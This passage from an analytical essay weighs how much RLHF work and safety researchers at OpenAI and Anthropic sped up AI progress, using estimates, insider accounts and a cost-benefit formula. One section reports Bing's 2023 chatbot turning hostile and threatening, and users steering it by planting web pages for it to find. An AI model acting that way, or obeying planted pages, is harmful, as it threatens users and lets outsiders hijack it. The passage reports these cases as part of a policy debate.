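| Christiano | 2% to 5% more investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | all effects of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano's figure with Habryka's multiplier | 2% to 5% more investment, aimed at general AI | 3–10 weeks |
| Habryka | investment and a worse race | 8–16 weeks |

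Christiano used a different calculation to estimate his own effect. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those four years, and 0.3% would be about four days. He described this as a wild guess, but thought it put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI.

All the rows but the first concern ChatGPT or the investment it attracted, so RLHF accounts for only part of each. Habryka put that part at half or more, while Christiano thought it was much less. The estimate must also be reduced to reflect the chance that somebody else would have used RLHF at about the same time. If ChatGPT saved 16 weeks, RLHF accounted for half of that, and there was an even chance that RLHF would have arrived on time without the safety researchers, their expected contribution was four weeks.

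Shortly after making these estimates, Habryka learned that ChatGPT had reached about 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch. Analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. The increase was reasonable as a judgement about ChatGPT, but the product's popularity doesn't show whether people liked the training method or the free chat window.

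### The evidence from Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. It also called itself Sydney, and it became hostile and threatening in some conversations. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. Habryka took this as the experiment he and Christiano had lacked, in which a company tried the next best method on a strong model and the product behaved too badly to be commercially viable.

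Gwern's account of the training was a guess, and the chatbot had other problems. It could search the web, so users tried to steer its behaviour by publishing pages for it to find. It also repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had gone through RLHF. Microsoft may have trained it badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that Microsoft could not make the chatbot as well behaved as ChatGPT by imitation alone.

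Even if Gwern was right that Bing's chatbot lacked RLHF, the case is ambiguous evidence about acceleration. The lack of RLHF would not have stopped Microsoft from releasing the chatbot, but by then ChatGPT had given Microsoft a reason to hurry. The case fits a more limited claim, that RLHF helps companies avoid embarrassing failures and so makes them more willing to keep a chatbot in public use.

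### "Moderate accelerationists"

Safety researchers may have sped up progress more by helping to train large language models than through RLHF. Christiano thought this help was the better argument against his circle. The two were connected. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted larger models at OpenAI partly because a model had to be quite capable before people could usefully give it feedback about human values.

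Remmelt Ellen, who had helped run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, made this the main point of a long essay attacking Anthropic in 2025. Ellen called the company's founders "moderate accelerationists" and made clear that the essay argued only one side. Drawing on Hao's reporting, Ellen described how Amodei had pressed OpenAI to build GPT-3 as fast as possible, using 10,000 advanced chips at once when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead and use the lead to make its models safe before releasing them. But in January 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen objected that this drew competitors' attention to building larger models faster, and thought the opening of the later GPT-3 paper read like the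 start of a recipe for making AI more capable.

Staff who moved between companies helped spread safety methods, but they also spread the idea of building larger language models. Geoffrey Irving brought DeepMind a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger models, and GPT-3 then helped convince DeepMind to put more resources into them.

Ellen estimated that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, since Google and the large Chinese companies did not commit fully until they saw ChatGPT succeed. Their hesitation is good evidence against the claim that everything would have happened at the same speed anyway. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's founders sped things up, because OpenAI had other leaders who wanted to build larger models. Ilya Sutskever directed much of that effort, and Alec Radford had started the GPT series.

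An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee also disagreed about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had written down in advance what would be grounds for resigning, including a serious or deliberate violation of the company's scaling policy, and said none of these things had happened. The reply is evidence that somebody inside the company sincerely disagreed, but readers can't use it to check Ellen's account because the employee had no time to list the errors and relied partly on information that isn't public.

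Other insiders have reached the opposite conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly.

Another reader defended people like Amodei without denying that they had sped up AI development. The reader argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, with any delay being secondary, and asked how long a delay would make that worthwhile. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, similarly thought its founders would have found the money elsewhere, and he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused to invest.

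In a 2023 argument about careful AI companies, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, by three to five months. The critic reasoned that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a competitor. The other participant answered that releasing a product months early does not bring transformative AI forward by as much, because research continues whether or not the public can use the results, and that an early release also gives governments more warning.

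### Earlier adoption against both costs

The strategy's main benefit is that other laboratories take up safer practices sooner than they otherwise would have. A simple balance sets this against both costs:

*N* = *a* × *v* − *F* − *t* × *h*

Here *N* is the net benefit, *a* is how many months earlier the practice spread, and *v* is the value of each of those months. *F* is the value of the research given up, *t* is how many months sooner dangerous AI arrives, and *h* is the harm from each month lost.

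| Input | Available estimate for RLHF | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | about 12 months, from Cotra's guess | whether companies would have used something equally good |
| *t* | from a few days to 16 weeks | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success |
| *v* | none | whether RLHF helps with systems that people can't judge |
| *h* | none | how well people would use the extra time |
| *F* | none | what the researchers would have done instead |

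Leaving aside the research forgone, the strategy was worthwhile if *v*/*h* was greater than *t*/*a*. With an acceleration of four days, a month of earlier adoption needs to be worth only about 1% as much as a month of extra time before dangerous AI, and with 16 weeks, about 31% as much. Any research forgone raises both percentages.

People disagree even about whether *h* is positive. Christiano argued that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI, then invest more suddenly once they realized their mistake. He would rather companies were already spending $10 billion than $1 billion on training a dangerous model, because companies spending less would have more room to speed up. Cotra wasn't fully convinced that faster progress was bad overall. Ellen replied that such arguments depend on the technology being inevitable and are just as convenient for someone who only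 wants to win the race. Another critic doubted that more capable systems would make safety research easier, since reckless people could use them too and careful people would have less reason to trust them.

The numbers in the formula also depend on one another. If another company would have developed RLHF a month later, the safety researchers sped up AI very little, but they also brought the method forward by only a month. A defender who counts a year of earlier adoption as a benefit can't then call RLHF inevitable when calculating the harm. The acceleration could still be much smaller than the gain in adoption, because a company without RLHF might have released a successful chatbot trained another way.

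A commenter on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, tried to avoid these difficulties by comparing budgets. The commenter thought humanity would be very unlikely to survive if $200 billion went to capabilities research and $0.1 billion to alignment, but did not think so if the amounts were $210 billion and $1 billion. The second budget has 5% more for capabilities and ten times as much for alignment, so it seems almost obviously safer, but only if the additional $0.9 billion pays for research that reduces the danger. Hubinger worried that such money would go into engineering products, and Wentworth worried that it would go into results that merely looked good.
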